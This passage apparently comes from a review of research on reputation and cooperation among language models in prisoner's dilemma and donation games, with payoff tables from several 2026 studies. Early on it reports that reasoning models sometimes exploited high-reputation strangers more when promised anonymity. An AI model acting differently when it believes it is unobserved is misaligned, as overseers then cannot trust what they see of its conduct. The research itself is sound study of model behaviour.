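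In half of the trials, the models were told that future opponents would see their move, and in the other half they were promised anonymity. Publicity raised cooperation by 0.12 among the reasoning models and by 0.04 among the others. In the anonymous trials, reasoning models sometimes defected more against a stranger with a perfect score than against one with a score of 4, as if exploiting a safe victim. Jung and colleagues also report how often the models cooperated without any score, but they had only ten such trials, too few for a useful baseline.

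Responding to the stranger's score did not raise a model's payoff. In a single anonymous game, defecting yields a higher payoff whatever the score. The public trials also ended after one move, so the future opponents existed only in the prompt. The gradient therefore shows that the models follow something like a norm of treating people as they have treated others, not that they calculate what a reputation is worth.

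### When estimating the partner leads to defection

In a separate test, the same models played 30 rounds against one opponent, and one reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, used a perceived cooperation ratio in its written reasoning. In one example, it estimated from the history that its opponent cooperated about half the time. It then calculated an expected 3 points for defecting and 1.5 for cooperating, and defected.

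The arithmetic is correct for a single game, where defecting earns more whatever the partner's chance of cooperating, as the payoff formula for fixed-probability agents shows. The estimate therefore doesn't matter when choosing a move. It would help in deciding whether to play, but the model could not decline.

The argument also holds for any number of rounds, provided that the partner never reacts. The opponents in this test did react. Jung and colleagues took them from an earlier experiment with people, and each one chose its next move with a probability that depended on the last round. Two were "generous" and two "extortionate", meaning that they tried to secure a larger share of the gains. The published probabilities imply the following long-run averages:

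| Opponent | Its cooperation ratio if you always cooperate | Your payoff | Its cooperation ratio if you always defect | Your payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly generous | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.31 | 2.23 |
| Mildly generous | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.14 | 1.57 |
| Mildly extortionate | 0.85 | 2.54 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Strongly extortionate | 0.64 | 1.91 | 0 | 1.00 |

Steady cooperation does better than steady defection against all four opponents, even the most extortionate. The mistake was to treat the observed cooperation ratio as a property of the opponent. The same opponent would have a ratio of 1 against one player and 0.31 against another, so an estimate of 0.5 partly reflects the model's own earlier moves.

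The reasoning fails in a similar way when later partners can see a player's record. Defecting against a sure cooperator gains 2 points. But if that leads just one later partner to defect instead of cooperating, a player that has gone back to cooperating gets 0 points from that partner instead of 3, and ends up 1 point worse off. The same happens if a later partner who would have cooperated refuses to play, because the player misses the 3 points from that game.

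Qwen3's error depended at least partly on the prompt. Jung and colleagues added one sentence reminding the model that the best move for one round may not give the highest total. With this reminder, the gap between its cooperation rates with generous and extortionate opponents rose from 0.53 to 0.80, mainly because it kept cooperating with the generous ones. The same sentence had almost no effect on Llama 3.1, which cooperated slightly more with extortionate opponents either way.

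### Reputation among models that maximize their own points

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all released in 2025, as well as the older GPT-4o and a smaller Qwen model. The prompt told each model to maximize its own points, and the prisoner's dilemma had the same payoffs as in the experiment of Ma and colleagues. Models could submit a probability of cooperating instead of a definite move, so a model could have chosen to act as a fixed-probability agent. GPT-4o sometimes randomized to "stay unpredictable", even after recognizing that one action was better.

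The study compared single games with repeated play against one partner and with two reputation conditions, in which partners changed every round. In the simpler reputation condition, a model saw what had happened in its partner's last three rounds. In the richer one, it also saw the records of the partner's earlier partners, and of their partners in turn. With these payoffs, the average score equals 1 plus the share of cooperative moves, so the published averages translate directly:

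| Condition | Average payoff | Share of cooperative moves |
|---|---|---|
| Single game, no record | 1.10 | 10% |
| Changing partners, partner's recent games | 1.41 | 41% |
| Changing partners, also the partners' partners | 1.36 | 36% |
| Same partner repeatedly | 1.77 | 77% |

Reputation helped, but much less than meeting the same partner again. The extra layer of information did not help, and across the study's four games the condition that included it also did somewhat worse.

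The models defected in 80 to 100 percent of cases when their partner had defected in the previous round. They cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history yet. Uncertainty about the other player's intentions appeared in the reasoning behind 58 percent of decisions under reputation, while reciprocity did not appear as a reason. A model that punishes defection but does not reward cooperation gives its partners little reason to maintain a good record.

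The game, rather than the models, may explain part of the weak result. Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium in both reputation conditions if play is likely to continue, but their proof for the simpler condition allows threats that no player would want to carry out. For large populations whose records count only defections, Clark and colleagues have a stricter requirement, g < l/(1+l). Here g and l are both 1, so the requirement is not met, because 1 is greater than 1/2. Defection is therefore close to what theory predicts for selfish players who know only a partner's own moves.

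That argument does not explain everything the models did. They cooperated more when the prompt included fewer past rounds, and Ma and colleagues found a similar effect in people. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that models may handle long histories poorly. The models also cooperated more when the game was less likely to continue, which is hard to explain as strategic reasoning because a shorter future makes a reputation less valuable.

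GPT-4o was the only model that still cooperated regularly in the single game, where it earned the least. It earned the most in both reputation conditions, possibly because its partners treated it better on account of its record. But each combination was run only three times, so this could be chance.

### Gossip in place of a number

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) let the models write the record themselves. They used a donation game in which one agent at a time decides whether to give up some of its own payoff to benefit another. Agents never met the same partner twice, so none could return a favor directly. After each decision, the recipient could broadcast a message about the donor to the whole group, in one of five tones ranging from praise to harsh criticism. They tested eight models from 2024 and 2025, with five runs each.

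| Model | Cooperation without gossip | Cooperation with gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0 | 1.00 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 0.98 |
| Kimi K2 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.36 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0 | 0.94 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.08 | 0.60 |

In these runs, the prompt described a game without a fixed end. When the models knew the last round in advance, the reasoning models mostly defected despite the gossip, as theory predicts for selfish players, while some chat models kept cooperating. Cooperation generally rose when the prompt gave future payoffs more weight, especially among the reasoning models. By contrast, in the study by Tewolde and colleagues, cooperation was higher when the expected future was shorter. The two studies used different games, models and records, so it is unclear which of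 these differences matters.

Agents that never donated finished with a balance of −4 and constant donors with 4, so each agent's record contained only four donation decisions per run. Four decisions are too few to estimate a fixed ρ well, but these agents were not trying to estimate one. When Zhu and colleagues added an agent that always defected, the others cooperated with it less and less as its defections and the complaints about it accumulated.

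Zhu and colleagues also tested the effect of false reports, using two attackers that always defected, praised each other and slandered everyone else. Most models still earned more than the attackers, because they compared the messages with their own experience and discounted those that did not fit. Teacy and colleagues built this kind of check into TRAVOS by hand.

To test whether the words mattered, the researchers replaced the messages with a 0 or a 1 for each act. Cooperation dropped sharply if the agents had no shared understanding of which number was good. Even when the prompt told them, several models cooperated less than they had with gossip. Nesterov's participants likewise cooperated more when they could read reviews than when they saw only star ratings.
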